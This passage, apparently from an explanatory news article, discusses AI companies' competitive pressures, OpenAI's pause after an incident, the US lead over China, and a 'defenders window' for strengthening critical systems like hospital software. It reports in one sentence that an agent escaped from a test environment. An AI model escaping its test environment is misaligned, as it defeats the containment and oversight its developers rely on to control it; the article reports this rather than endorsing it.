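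A company that holds back alone also loses ground to its competitors. Constantin reports that when an agent escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind careless ones, but an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

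Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. The size of that lead limits how long the precautions can last. If American companies were nine months ahead, for example, they could pause for at most nine months before their rivals caught up, and for less if those rivals sped up.

Public preparation depends much less on what rivals do. A hospital that repairs its software and tests its backups is safer whether or not China agrees to a limit on AI, and it can begin before anyone has decided how to measure that limit. Brockman uses the term "defenders window" for the time when advanced AI can strengthen critical systems before attackers have similar tools. OpenAI compares it with a closing window for governments to establish safeguards.
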